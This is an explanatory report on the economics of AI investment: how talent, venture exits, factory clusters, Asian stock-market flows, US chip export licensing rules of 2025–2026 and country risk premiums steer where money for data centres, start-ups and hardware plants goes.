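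In a similar but smaller dispute in Indonesia, the governor of West Java halted a data centre by the operator BDx over missing permits and an unfinished environmental assessment. A provincial official said the province supported the investment but the developer had to follow the rules (Khalisha, 2026, *Govt suspends BDx data center project in West Java amid environmental concern*). Indonesia could gain from limits elsewhere in the region. *Southeast Asia’s AI boom tests data center sustainability* (Harjani, 2026) describes it as a potential growth hub that still has to solve power supply and cooling.

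## What attracts investment in AI companies and hardware factories?

AI companies attract money in places with skilled engineers, paying customers and someone who will eventually buy the company. Hardware factories usually go where other electronics factories already operate. Cheap power and land can attract data centres, but they are rarely enough to attract investment in AI companies or hardware factories.

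The number of people each investment employs helps explain the difference. The data centre in the earlier cost example had one worker per megawatt, or one for every $44 million spent. Micron expects its $7 billion plant in Singapore, which will package memory for AI chips, to employ about 1,400 people at first and 3,000 later, or one for every $2 million to $5 million. A start-up may spend most of its money on salaries. A data-centre owner can fly in specialists during construction and then hire a few dozen technicians, but a packaging plant or research laboratory needs hundreds of trained people who live nearby.

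### From university to the sale of the company

Universities train engineers, some of whom learn to build products at a large company before starting their own. The start-up needs customers, and its investors eventually need to sell their stakes, either to a bigger company or through a stock-market listing. Founders who make money from the sale often back the next start-ups. If a country lacks customers or buyers for these stakes, its engineers tend to move to one that has them.

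India has many AI researchers and inventors, but few relative to its population. Zeki, a firm that tracks such people outside China, counted 50,460 in India in 2025, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site citing Stanford University's *AI Index*. Only the United States had more, with 220,520, and Germany had 48,520. India's total is about 35 per million people, compared with about 640 in the United States and 580 in Germany.

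India has 23% as many AI researchers and inventors as the United States, but its AI companies attracted about $1.2 billion of private investment in 2024, roughly 1% of the American total of $109 billion. A few very large funding rounds for companies such as OpenAI and xAI inflate the American figure, so the gap for an ordinary start-up is narrower.

Brazil has a smaller pool of researchers, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it alongside Turkey and Mexico as a country where the number of graduates in information and communications technology has recently grown faster than in the United States. Fast growth is easier from a smaller base, and an ordinary computing degree doesn't make someone an AI researcher. But many start-ups don't need researchers, because they adapt existing models to one industry. Graf and colleagues note that such companies tend to have small teams.

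African countries have the least capital. African technology companies of all kinds raised about $2.2 billion in equity in 2024, about two-thirds of it in Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and South Africa. AI companies worldwide raised more than a hundred times as much in 2025. The deals below illustrate the size of individual investments. All are early funding rounds except the sale of InstaDeep.

| Company | Country of origin | Business | Deal |
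|---|---|---|---|
| InstaDeep | Tunisia | AI for planning and biology | Sold in 2023 for up to £562 million |
| Sarvam AI | India | Models for Indian languages | $41 million, 2023 |
| Enter | Brazil | Handling companies' lawsuits | $35 million, 2025 |
| Amini | Kenya | Environmental data | $4 million, 2023 |
| Lelapa AI | South Africa | Tools for African languages | $2.5 million, 2023 |

Enter had customers in Brazil because consumers there file millions of lawsuits against banks, airlines and telephone companies. InstaDeep began in Tunis but moved its headquarters to London, and the German drug company BioNTech bought it. Tunisia supplied founders and engineers, but most of the customers, investors and buyers were abroad.

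A foreign company that opens a research laboratory needs only the first part of the chain, the engineers, because it already has customers and shareholders elsewhere. Google opened AI laboratories in Accra and Bengaluru in 2019. In India, foreign companies have more than 1,700 offices that do engineering, data and back-office work for the parent company. These offices employed about 1.9 million people in 2024. They train future founders, but they also compete with start-ups for staff and can usually pay more.

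### When researchers leave

More AI researchers left India than arrived in 2025. India scored −16.9 on Stanford's scale of net migration, where a negative number means a loss, the lowest score of any country covered. Canada scored −7.1 and Germany −2.4, according to ETV Bharat, an Indian broadcaster. The same pattern holds across other professions, with about 357,000 highly skilled people leaving India and 132,000 arriving, according to BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026).

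The number of AI scholars moving to the United States, long their main destination, has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford index figures reported in The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool*. About half of that fall came in the last year. India still has a net loss of AI talent. *Talent in talent out*, a data brief by the European think tank interface, found that people trained in India make up a growing share of AI workers across the main destination countries, while the share trained in China is shrinking.

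The United Arab Emirates attracts skilled workers trained in other countries. Pillai's *UAE Ranks Second Globally for AI Talent Migration* reports, based on LinkedIn data, that the country ranked second in the world for net AI migration in 2025, and BCG counted nearly 194,000 highly skilled arrivals in all fields. A rich country can therefore recruit engineers before its universities produce many. But recruits can leave quickly, and BCG considers it too early to tell how the 2026 war will affect migration.

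The chance to emigrate can help the industry at home. Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales studied the software boom of the 1990s and 2000s in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*. The chance of an American job led many Indians to study computer science. The United States capped its visas, so many graduates stayed in India, and others returned when their visas ran out. India's software exports eventually overtook America's. The same could happen in AI if enough people train in the hope of leaving and then stay. It is less likely in a small country whose few specialists can all find jobs abroad.

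### Why investors care about the eventual sale

Most start-ups fail, so a venture fund needs a few very large successes. Suppose a $50 million fund puts $2.5 million into each of 20 companies and aims to return $150 million after ten years, or about 11.6% a year. If 13 companies fail and five return only the original investment, the fund gets back $12.5 million. The last two must bring in the other $137.5 million, or about $69 million each. If the fund owns 10% of each by then, each company has to sell for nearly $700 million.

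InstaDeep sold for up to about $680 million, one of the largest sales of an African-founded AI company. A fund that invested only in African AI companies would need two sales of that size. A smaller fund could manage with smaller sales, but it would spend much of its money on running costs.

Currency losses make it harder for foreign funds to reach their target return. If a company earns its income in a currency that loses 8% a year against the dollar, the same income is worth 43% as much in dollars after ten years (0.92^10). The company's value in local currency would have to be 2.3 times higher to give a foreign fund the return it would get at a stable exchange rate. This is one reason investors prefer start-ups that sell to customers abroad.

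India is better placed here because companies have raised around $20 billion a year through new listings on its stock exchanges. Fractal Analytics, which sells AI and data services to large companies, listed in February 2026, although its shares closed below the offer price on the first day. Brazil's main exchange had no new listings from 2022 to 2025, so a Brazilian founder had to find a corporate buyer or list in New York, which generally suits only large companies.

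### A large home market and a well-documented language

Software costs a lot to develop and little to copy, so companies in a large market can spread the cost over more customers. If a speech assistant costs $5 million a year to build and maintain in one language, and each customer brings in $2 a year after running costs, the company needs 2.5 million customers to break even. That is 0.4% of the roughly 600 million people who speak Hindi, but about 17% of the 15 million who speak Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda.

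A large population matters less to investors if few people can pay. Graf and colleagues list low purchasing power, scattered groups of customers and gaps in digital skills among the reasons that AI start-ups in emerging markets find it hard to predict their income. An African start-up may also have to deal with a new currency, payment system and regulator each time it enters a neighbouring country, while one in India or Brazil can reach hundreds of millions of people under one set of national rules.

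Language matters because AI models learn from examples of it. Portuguese makes up about 2% of the pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training, compared with about 0.2% for Hindi and roughly 0.01% for Swahili. A Brazilian company can therefore start with a foreign model that already works well in Portuguese, while a Kenyan company may first have to pay people to record, write and label Swahili.

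But a well-documented language also attracts competitors. OpenAI and Google can sell Brazilians the same models they sell everywhere, and a local chatbot offers little that theirs don't. Graf and colleagues expect lasting advantages to come from data that rivals cannot get, links to national payment and identity systems, and products that work on slow connections. A company with good Swahili recordings might therefore be harder to displace than a Brazilian company with a general chatbot, though its market would be smaller. UNCTAD also considers local, industry-specific data more useful to firms than large amounts of general data, because many AI tools reflect how businesses and consumers behave in rich countries.

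Investors are likely to be most interested in large markets with a problem that foreign products handle badly. Examples include litigation in Brazil and phone services for the many Indians who prefer speaking to typing.

### Why electronics factories gather in the same places

Fabrication plants make chips on discs of silicon, packaging plants cut up the discs, then connect and test the chips, and assembly plants build servers from the finished parts. Fabrication is the hardest to attract. UNCTAD notes that an advanced plant can cost more than $10 billion, and it depends on special equipment, pure chemicals, reliable utilities and years of experience. The United States took 47% of the value of foreign semiconductor projects announced between 2020 and 2025, the European Union 17% and Japan 9%. All other countries together took 27%.

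Chips are small and valuable, so they are cheap to ship, and a factory doesn't need to be near the people who use AI. Being near other factories helps more. Suppose a supplier of pure chemicals needs $10 million a year to run a local depot. Ten plants could split that at $1 million each, while a lone plant would have to pay it all. Repairs are faster too. If a plant loses $1 million a day when idle and breaks down five times a year, having a repair engineer in the same city rather than three days away saves $15 million a year. Each new plant also trains technicians whom the next one can hire.

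Intel's history in Costa Rica shows that a skilled workforce can help a country keep engineering jobs but may not be enough to keep a factory when the company has larger plants elsewhere. Intel opened a packaging and testing plant there in the late 1990s, and the country trained more technicians to serve it. In 2014 Intel moved that work to Asia, where it had larger plants. It resumed some packaging and testing in Costa Rica a few years later, but in 2025 decided to move the work again, to Vietnam and Malaysia. It kept engineering and office jobs in Costa Rica both times.

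Malaysia has had electronics plants since the 1970s, when Intel and other foreign companies came to Penang for cheap labour. Electrical goods and electronics made up 38% of its exports in 2022, according to UNCTAD. The government now has a plan worth about $5.3 billion that includes training 60,000 engineers, so the industry still needs more skilled people than the country has.

Vietnam started later, offering foreign electronics companies industrial parks with ready land, simple permits and tax breaks from the late 2000s. Samsung began making phones in Bac Ninh, near Hanoi, in 2009, and Amkor opened a packaging plant in the same province in 2023. Amkor therefore already had staff and suppliers in Vietnam when UNCTAD recorded its $4.5 billion project there in 2025. But UNCTAD found that Vietnamese firms supplied little of what the foreign factories used, so a factory can attract other foreign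 factories without doing much for local companies.

Micron's Singapore plant follows the same pattern, since the company has made memory chips there for more than 25 years. The plant will produce high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Singapore's wages are much higher than Vietnam's, so cheap labour can't explain Micron's choice. Foxconn and other companies had long assembled electronics in Mexico for American buyers when Foxconn announced in 2024 that it was building a very large plant there for Nvidia's AI servers.

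A country without such factories can try to start with simpler work. The Dominican Republic, which already makes goods for export in tax-free zones, adopted a semiconductor strategy in 2025 that aims to attract chip packaging, testing and circuit board production. It is too early to know whether investors will come.

An existing cluster doesn't guarantee more factories. Announced investment in supply-chain-heavy manufacturing in South-East Asia fell from $31 billion in 2024 to $14 billion in 2025, a drop UNCTAD links to uncertainty over supply chains. Clusters can also lose work. Rising wages and trade tensions have led some companies to move labour-intensive production out of China, much of it to South-East Asia.

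### Do skills attract investment or follow it?

The weight of research articles in the AIIPI cannot show whether research attracts investment or follows it, because the articles and deals come from overlapping years. Studies of India's earlier software industry offer better evidence, because some of them compared places that differed for reasons unrelated to investors.

Gauri Kartini Shastry's *Human Capital Response to Globalization* (2012) found that Indian districts where English was easier to learn gained more information-technology jobs after the country opened its economy in the 1990s. School enrolment also rose faster in those districts. People from different parts of India usually communicate in Hindi or English, so English has been relatively more attractive to learn where the local language is very different from Hindi. The reasons for this long predate the software industry. The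 job growth suggests that skills attract employers, and the rise in enrolment suggests that people respond to new jobs by getting more education.

Emily Oster and Bryce Millett Steinberg tested the second effect more directly in *Do IT Service Centers Promote School Enrollment?* (2013). They tracked individual schools before and after a call centre or similar office opened nearby. Enrolment rose by 5.7%, entirely in schools that taught in English, and the effect faded within a short distance. If the cause had been richer parents, other schools would probably have gained pupils too.

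Factory jobs can lead students to leave school early. David Atkin's *Endogenous Skill Acquisition and Export Manufacturing in Mexico* (2016) compared areas where export factories opened at different times between 1986 and 2000. For every 25 jobs created, about one student left school after grade 9 instead of continuing to grade 12, because a factory wage was available immediately. Server assembly could also draw students out of school if it hires teenagers with little schooling, whereas a chip-packaging plant that needs technicians might encourage them to stay.

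These studies cover call centres, software and older factories, so their findings may not fully apply to AI. A call centre needs hundreds of workers with a secondary education, while an AI start-up may need ten people with advanced degrees, who take much longer to train. AI companies are therefore more likely to go where the skills already exist. The case for training people before companies arrive is weaker for simple assembly, which employers can teach in weeks.

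A government that trains engineers without attracting employers may lose the engineers to other countries, but if it attracts an employer first, the company may import its senior staff. Singapore and Malaysia did some of both, starting with simple assembly and expanding technical training as factories took on harder work.

### Why stock-market money went to Taiwan and South Korea

Stock market investors can only invest in AI through companies that are listed. Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korea has Samsung and SK Hynix, which make the memory chips used with them. India's large technology companies mostly sell software services and outsourcing, which AI might replace. Indian software shares fell about 6% in one day in February 2026, after Anthropic released tools that automate office work.

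Stock returns differed in the same way. South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, rose by about 76% in 2025 and Taiwan's by about 26%, compared with 10% for India's Nifty 50. In the first half of 2026, the KOSPI nearly doubled again and Taiwan's index gained 62%, according to AsiaOne's *Foreigners dump Asia stocks at record pace as AI winners get crowded* (2026).

Foreign investors were nevertheless selling. The figures below are LSEG data, taken from AsiaOne for the half-year and from EconoTimes' *Taiwan, South Korea Lead October’s $49.77 Billion Asian Equity Outflow* (2026) for October.

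| Net foreign purchases of shares ($ billion) | January to June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | −70.8 | −14.6 |
| Taiwan | −29.6 | −30.7 |
| India, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines | −37.0 | −4.5 |
| **Total** | **−137.4** | **−49.8** |

Funds can sell shares in a rising market just to keep their portfolio allocations steady. Suppose a fund has $100, keeps 20% of it in South Korea, and sees its Korean shares double while its other holdings stay flat. It now has $40 of Korean shares in a $120 portfolio, or 33%, and must sell $16 of them to get back to 20%. The statistics then show $16 of foreign selling, although the fund still has $24 in South Korea, $4 more than it started with. European rules also generally stop an ordinary fund from holding more than 10% of its assets in one company, so a manager whose TSMC stake grows past that limit has to sell.

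BNY, an American bank that holds securities for large investors, found that mutual and pension funds did most of the selling of Korean shares in June. It interpreted this as profit-taking and rebalancing, not a rejection of Korea. Domestic investors bought the shares. Other Asian markets did not benefit much, since foreigners also sold $37 billion of shares in the five with few AI hardware companies.

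Foreign investors bought a net $4.72 billion of shares across the seven markets in August, a brief return after nine months of selling, according to AsiaOne's *Asian stocks draw foreign buyers after 9-month selloff* (2026).

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 91% of foreign selling of Asian shares in October, up from 73% in the first half, and Taiwan had its largest monthly outflow since at least 2008. Prices were now falling, so funds were no longer selling just to trim holdings that had grown too large. The Star's *Foreign investors pull out US$50bil from Asian equities in October* (2026) attributes the selling to worries about hyperscalers' cash spending and fears of stricter AI rules around the US midterm elections. Foreigners also sold $3.6 billion of Indian shares that month, but bought $5.68 billion of them in early November, while still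 pulling money out of the region as a whole.

Taiwan's market fell 6.2% on 20 November, ending its worst week since 1991 (Phillips, 2026, *Taiwan Stock Market Falls 6.2% to Cap Its Worst Week Since 1991*). South Korea's KOSPI fell 5.2% the same day. Three days later the KOSPI closed at 4,708.54, its lowest since mid-January, and the government prepared a fund to support share prices (Lee, 2026, *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*). According to Choi (2026), in *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market*, the market lost nearly half its value in five months. But the index had risen so much before then that it was still about 12% above its level at the end of 2025.

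Foreign investors also kept most of their South Korean shares. Xinhua's *Foreign investors sell S. Korean stocks for 2nd month in October* (2026) reports that, according to the Korean regulator, they sold a net 25.98 trillion won ($19.5 billion) of shares in October, more than LSEG's total. That was about 1.4% of the 1,899 trillion won of shares they still held, which made up 34% of the market.

The companies' sales held up as their shares fell. South Korea's exports in November were double those of a year earlier, mainly because of chips (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*). Samsung and SK Hynix pay for factories largely out of profits, so a lower share price doesn't immediately stop construction, though fewer orders would. On 4 December Korean shares fell another 5% after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets (The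 Korea Herald, 2026, *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak*). If American AI companies buy fewer chips as a result, Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers will have less money for new plants, regardless of conditions at home.

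## How do US chip export rules steer investment between countries?

US export rules steer investment by limiting which companies can bring the leading AI chips into which countries. Since 19 November 2026, a local company in Malaysia or Brazil has needed a US licence to import them, while an American company building in the same country has not. In any country, chips for a data centre that sells a lot of computing to Chinese-owned firms also need a licence. The rules probably favour American owners over local ones, and countries such as India over the five that the US has singled out, but it is too early for investment figures to confirm this.

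### Why US law covers chips made in Taiwan

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The chips still fall under US export law because the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with certain American software, technology or equipment, and every advanced chip plant depends on some of these. In December 2024, the US extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington. The US can put a company that breaks the rules on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts it off from American technology.

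The seller usually applies for the export licence, not the data-centre owner. If a Malaysian operator orders servers, the server maker asks who owns the operator, where the machines will be installed and who will use them. It then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department. Other departments, including Defense and State, can also review the application. The Bureau publishes its review policy for each type of buyer. Under a presumption of approval, the seller can expect a licence. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau will probably refuse, and under case-by-case review the outcome is open.

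Licences often carry conditions on security, customer checks and reporting. The owner may need another licence to resell the servers, even to a company in the same country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created an alternative for data centres. The Bureau vets a site in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it without a licence for each order.

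A licence that the Bureau eventually grants still costs money if it delays the opening, as a late grid connection does. A lender also has to consider that the Bureau might refuse the licence.

### From country quotas to individual deals

In 2022 the US began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. In November 2023 it extended the requirement to more than forty other countries, including the Gulf states, and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Malaysia, India and Brazil were not on the list, so their companies could import the chips without a licence.

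In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to almost every country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) describes its three tiers. Close allies were exempt from most licensing, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. All other countries could expect approval up to a national limit on computing power.

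That limit was measured in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Those chips and their servers would draw roughly 70 megawatts, as much as a small data center campus by 2025 standards. Large American cloud companies could get separate approval, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one middle-tier country.

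Those quotas never took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

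The US government has negotiated chip sales with individual buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, and G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. At about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, each company's chips would use about 63 megawatts, roughly a sixteenth of the capacity of the one-gigawatt campus that G42 is building with OpenAI and other partners. A Gulf company planning at that scale would need repeated approvals.

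The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the policy on sales to China itself. From January 2026, the Bureau would consider applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The rule limits shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires tests before export. Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China therefore pass through the United States, where they face a 25% tariff introduced the same week, or $2,500 on a $10,000 chip. Chips imported for American data centres are exempt from the tariff.

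The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned units abroad. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for a data centre in Shanghai and be refused one for the same chips in Johor. Some exporters believed the 2025 decision not to enforce the quotas had also suspended the older controls on such units. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that those controls still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives Singapore, the Emirates and Malaysia as examples of places where a seller cannot rely on the buyer's address.

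Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Malaysian-owned data centre could therefore legally buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company.

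### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports.

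It also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in, or with an ultimate owner in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. The Bureau will review applications case by case. Recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social-media users or products for online shoppers, are exempt from this second requirement.

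"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, which draw about a megawatt with their servers. It also equals about four of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks, and a large AI campus has hundreds of those racks. Splitting a customer's work between sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites share resources as a single network. A centre that starts with only local customers needs a licence when it takes on a large Chinese one.

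The official text makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirms was 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the Bureau collects comments and may still change it. Some news coverage described its status differently. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story from 16 November, reported that the rule took effect immediately, and the headline of Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) called it a proposal.

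| Part of the rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for new chips for data centres serving Chinese-owned firms | 19 November 2026 |
| End of the grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way | 30 days later, about 19 December 2026 |
| Public comments close | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres that already served such firms to get a licence | 90 days after 19 November, or 17 February 2027 |

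The last deadline is the least certain, because a data centre that misses it faces "future export restrictions" rather than an automatic shutdown. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

The table below shows who needs a licence to import advanced chips. The Gulf column reflects older requirements that the November rule restored.

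| Buyer | The five listed countries | India | Saudi Arabia and the Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | No, but the seller must report | No | Yes |
| Local company without Chinese customers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Either, if it sells significant computing to Chinese-owned firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who gains and who loses

No investment statistics yet cover the period since 19 November, so most of what follows is inference from the rule's terms and early reports.

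Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad probably lose the most. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that rented foreign computing makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of that is in South-East Asia, so the region would supply about 15% of China's computing power. Earlier export controls helped bring this business to the region, because Chinese firms that could not import the chips went where they could rent them.

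Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The figure could reach 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45%. Bridge and DayOne, the two largest operators that Garcia Herrero counts as China-linked, are heavily exposed because ByteDance is an important customer.

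Colocation operators own 84% of the region's data centres, and the effect on these landlords depends on who rents the space next. A landlord in Johor who replaces a Chinese tenant with Microsoft needs no licence, because Microsoft can bring in its own chips under the exemption. The new tenant may still demand a lower rent if many buildings become available at once. Garcia Herrero reports that American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling all four, so falling rents would hurt some American investors too.

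American cloud companies should gain in the listed countries because they keep easy access to chips while local competitors wait for licences. Local customers who need computing in the meantime may rent it from the American companies. But these companies lose some Chinese customers, because the limit on selling computing to Chinese-owned firms also applies to them.

Local operators that buy chips and rent them out have a harder time, even if they have no Chinese customers. Suppose a lender wants an extra two percentage points of return to cover the risk that a licence comes late or never. In the American cost example, raising the required return from 8% to 10% adds $0.62 million a year per megawatt, slightly more than the electricity bill. If licences come through quickly, lenders should ask for less extra return, and operators with American partners may avoid most of it.

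Early reports from Malaysia fit this account, though they are anecdotal. A property consultant cited in *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) expects projects that depend on Chinese customers to have trouble finding finance. An unnamed former project manager told the paper that up to half of the capacity already contracted in South-East Asia might never open. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35% of all approved investment. Those approvals predate the rule, so the next year's figures will be more informative.

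Banks also have money at stake. Since 2023, data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which are shared among several banks. South-East Asian banks supplied about $15 billion (31%). Garcia Herrero could trace only $3.6 billion of lending by Chinese and South-East Asian banks to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from China-linked customers, but the data are sparse.

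ByteDance's campus in Brazil is exposed to both parts of the rule, because Brazil is a listed country and the company is Chinese. The exemption for recommender systems might cover TikTok's video feed, but it does not appear to remove the separate licence requirement for shipments to Brazil. To train AI models there, ByteDance would need US approval for chips it could previously have rented from a Brazilian owner.

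The rules give India a limited advantage over Malaysia. An Indian conglomerate can still buy Nvidia's chips without a licence, whereas a Malaysian one can't, and that may attract cloud start-ups that would otherwise have chosen Johor. But the Chinese customers leaving Malaysia cannot simply move to India, since the limit on serving them applies there too. American hyperscalers are exempt, so they have no licensing reason to leave Malaysia. That leaves India the business of local and other foreign companies, which is probably a smaller part of the market.

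India could also lose its advantage. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials, and the Bureau threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. Congress may add further controls. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers want to include them in the annual defence bill. An investor who approved a Malaysian data centre in January 2025 and opened it two years later would have planned under quotas that no longer applied during construction, and would then have needed a licence for the last chips.

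### Security against market share

The Bureau mainly argues that banning chip sales to a company achieves little if the company can rent the same chips. It lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, algorithm theft and disinformation among the uses it wants to prevent. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The estimate that China rents almost a quarter of its computing abroad supports the argument that the gap in the rules was large.

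The five-country licence addresses a different problem, the diversion of hardware after delivery. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that they suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 24 November the US put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist. Malaysia told data centres not to host or serve them, according to Mustaffa. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister had already told operators to comply with the new rule. One suspected case does not show how common diversion is, and the licence also burdens honest local companies.

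Critics reply that countries denied American chips will buy Chinese ones, and will then depend on Chinese software, engineers and loans. The White House made much the same argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for exporting American AI systems to allies so that they would not turn to rivals. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, also commits the US to promoting its technology abroad. The exemption for American companies eases the conflict between restricting chips and promoting American technology, since a Malaysian bank can still rent Nvidia chips from Amazon, but it does less for a government that wants domestic companies to own the chips.

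### Are Chinese chips an alternative?

For most buyers outside China, Chinese AI chips are a poor substitute for Nvidia's in 2026. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55% to 75% below that of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. A buyer would need 2.2 to 4 of them to match one H100, and engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

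Slower chips need more building space and electricity to do the same work. In the American example, a megawatt costs $7.51 million a year for hardware and $2.02 million for the site and power. If that hardware ran at the H100's speed and a Chinese chip did 45% as much work for the same electricity, matching the output would raise the cost of the site and power to $4.49 million. To break even, the Chinese hardware could cost at most $5.04 million a year, spread over 2.2 times as many chips, so each chip could cost at most about 30% of Nvidia's price. At 25% of the H100's speed, the break-even price falls to about 5% of Nvidia's. Cheaper buildings and Chinese state loans could make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

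Limited supply also holds back Chinese chip exports. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has limited advanced capacity, which AI chip designers share with makers of phone and car chips. Chinese companies that lose their rented computing in Malaysia will want more Chinese AI chips at home, leaving fewer for export. The November rule may therefore make Chinese chips scarcer abroad in the short run, contrary to what the critics fear.

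Using Huawei's Ascend chips also carries legal risk. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that companies using certain Ascend chips could be breaking US export law, with penalties that include prison and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to install 3,000 Ascend processors, but the government withdrew the statement within days. Operators that also want Nvidia chips have a strong reason to avoid Huawei's.

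The critics' case is stronger over a longer period. Owners replace AI chips roughly every five years, so a company that cannot get a licence now will choose suppliers again in the early 2030s. If Chinese chips have caught up by then and US licences are still slow, a Malaysian or Brazilian operator could switch suppliers without replacing its building or grid connection.

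## How do institutions, political risk and war affect investors?

Investors require a higher return where a government may change the rules, a currency may fall or a war may reach the site. They seem to care more about whether a government keeps its promises than about whether voters can remove it. A wealthy state that puts its own money into a project can also make up for some weak institutions. Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026 tested whether state money could offset the risk of war too. Drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres, and Emirati officials began rethinking the region's largest AI project, but construction of its first phase continued.

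### Turning risk into a rate of return

An investor can estimate the cost of capital by adding a base rate that even the safest borrower pays, a country risk premium, and a charge for currency risk. The most widely used country risk premiums come from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. *Country Default Spreads and Risk Premiums* (Damodaran, 2026) starts from the credit rating that Moody's gives each government. Governments rated like Brazil's pay about 2.13 percentage points more interest than a default-free one. Damodaran multiplies this default spread by about 1.52, because shares in emerging markets are more volatile than government bonds. That gives Brazil a premium of 3.24%.

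Shareholders also want an extra 4.23% a year for holding shares, even in the safest countries. The dollar base rate was 3.95% in January 2026, according to NYU Stern's *Country Risk and Currencies* (2026), a presentation by Damodaran. The owner of an average company in Brazil would therefore want 3.95% + 4.23% + 3.24%, or about 11.4% a year in dollars.

| Country | Default spread | Country risk premium | Return shareholders require | Cost of capital, half borrowed |
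|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.23% | 0.23% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.42% | 0.64% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.51% | 0.78% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Malaysia | 1.02% | 1.55% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| India | 1.87% | 2.85% | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| Brazil | 2.13% | 3.24% | 11.4% | 9.8% |
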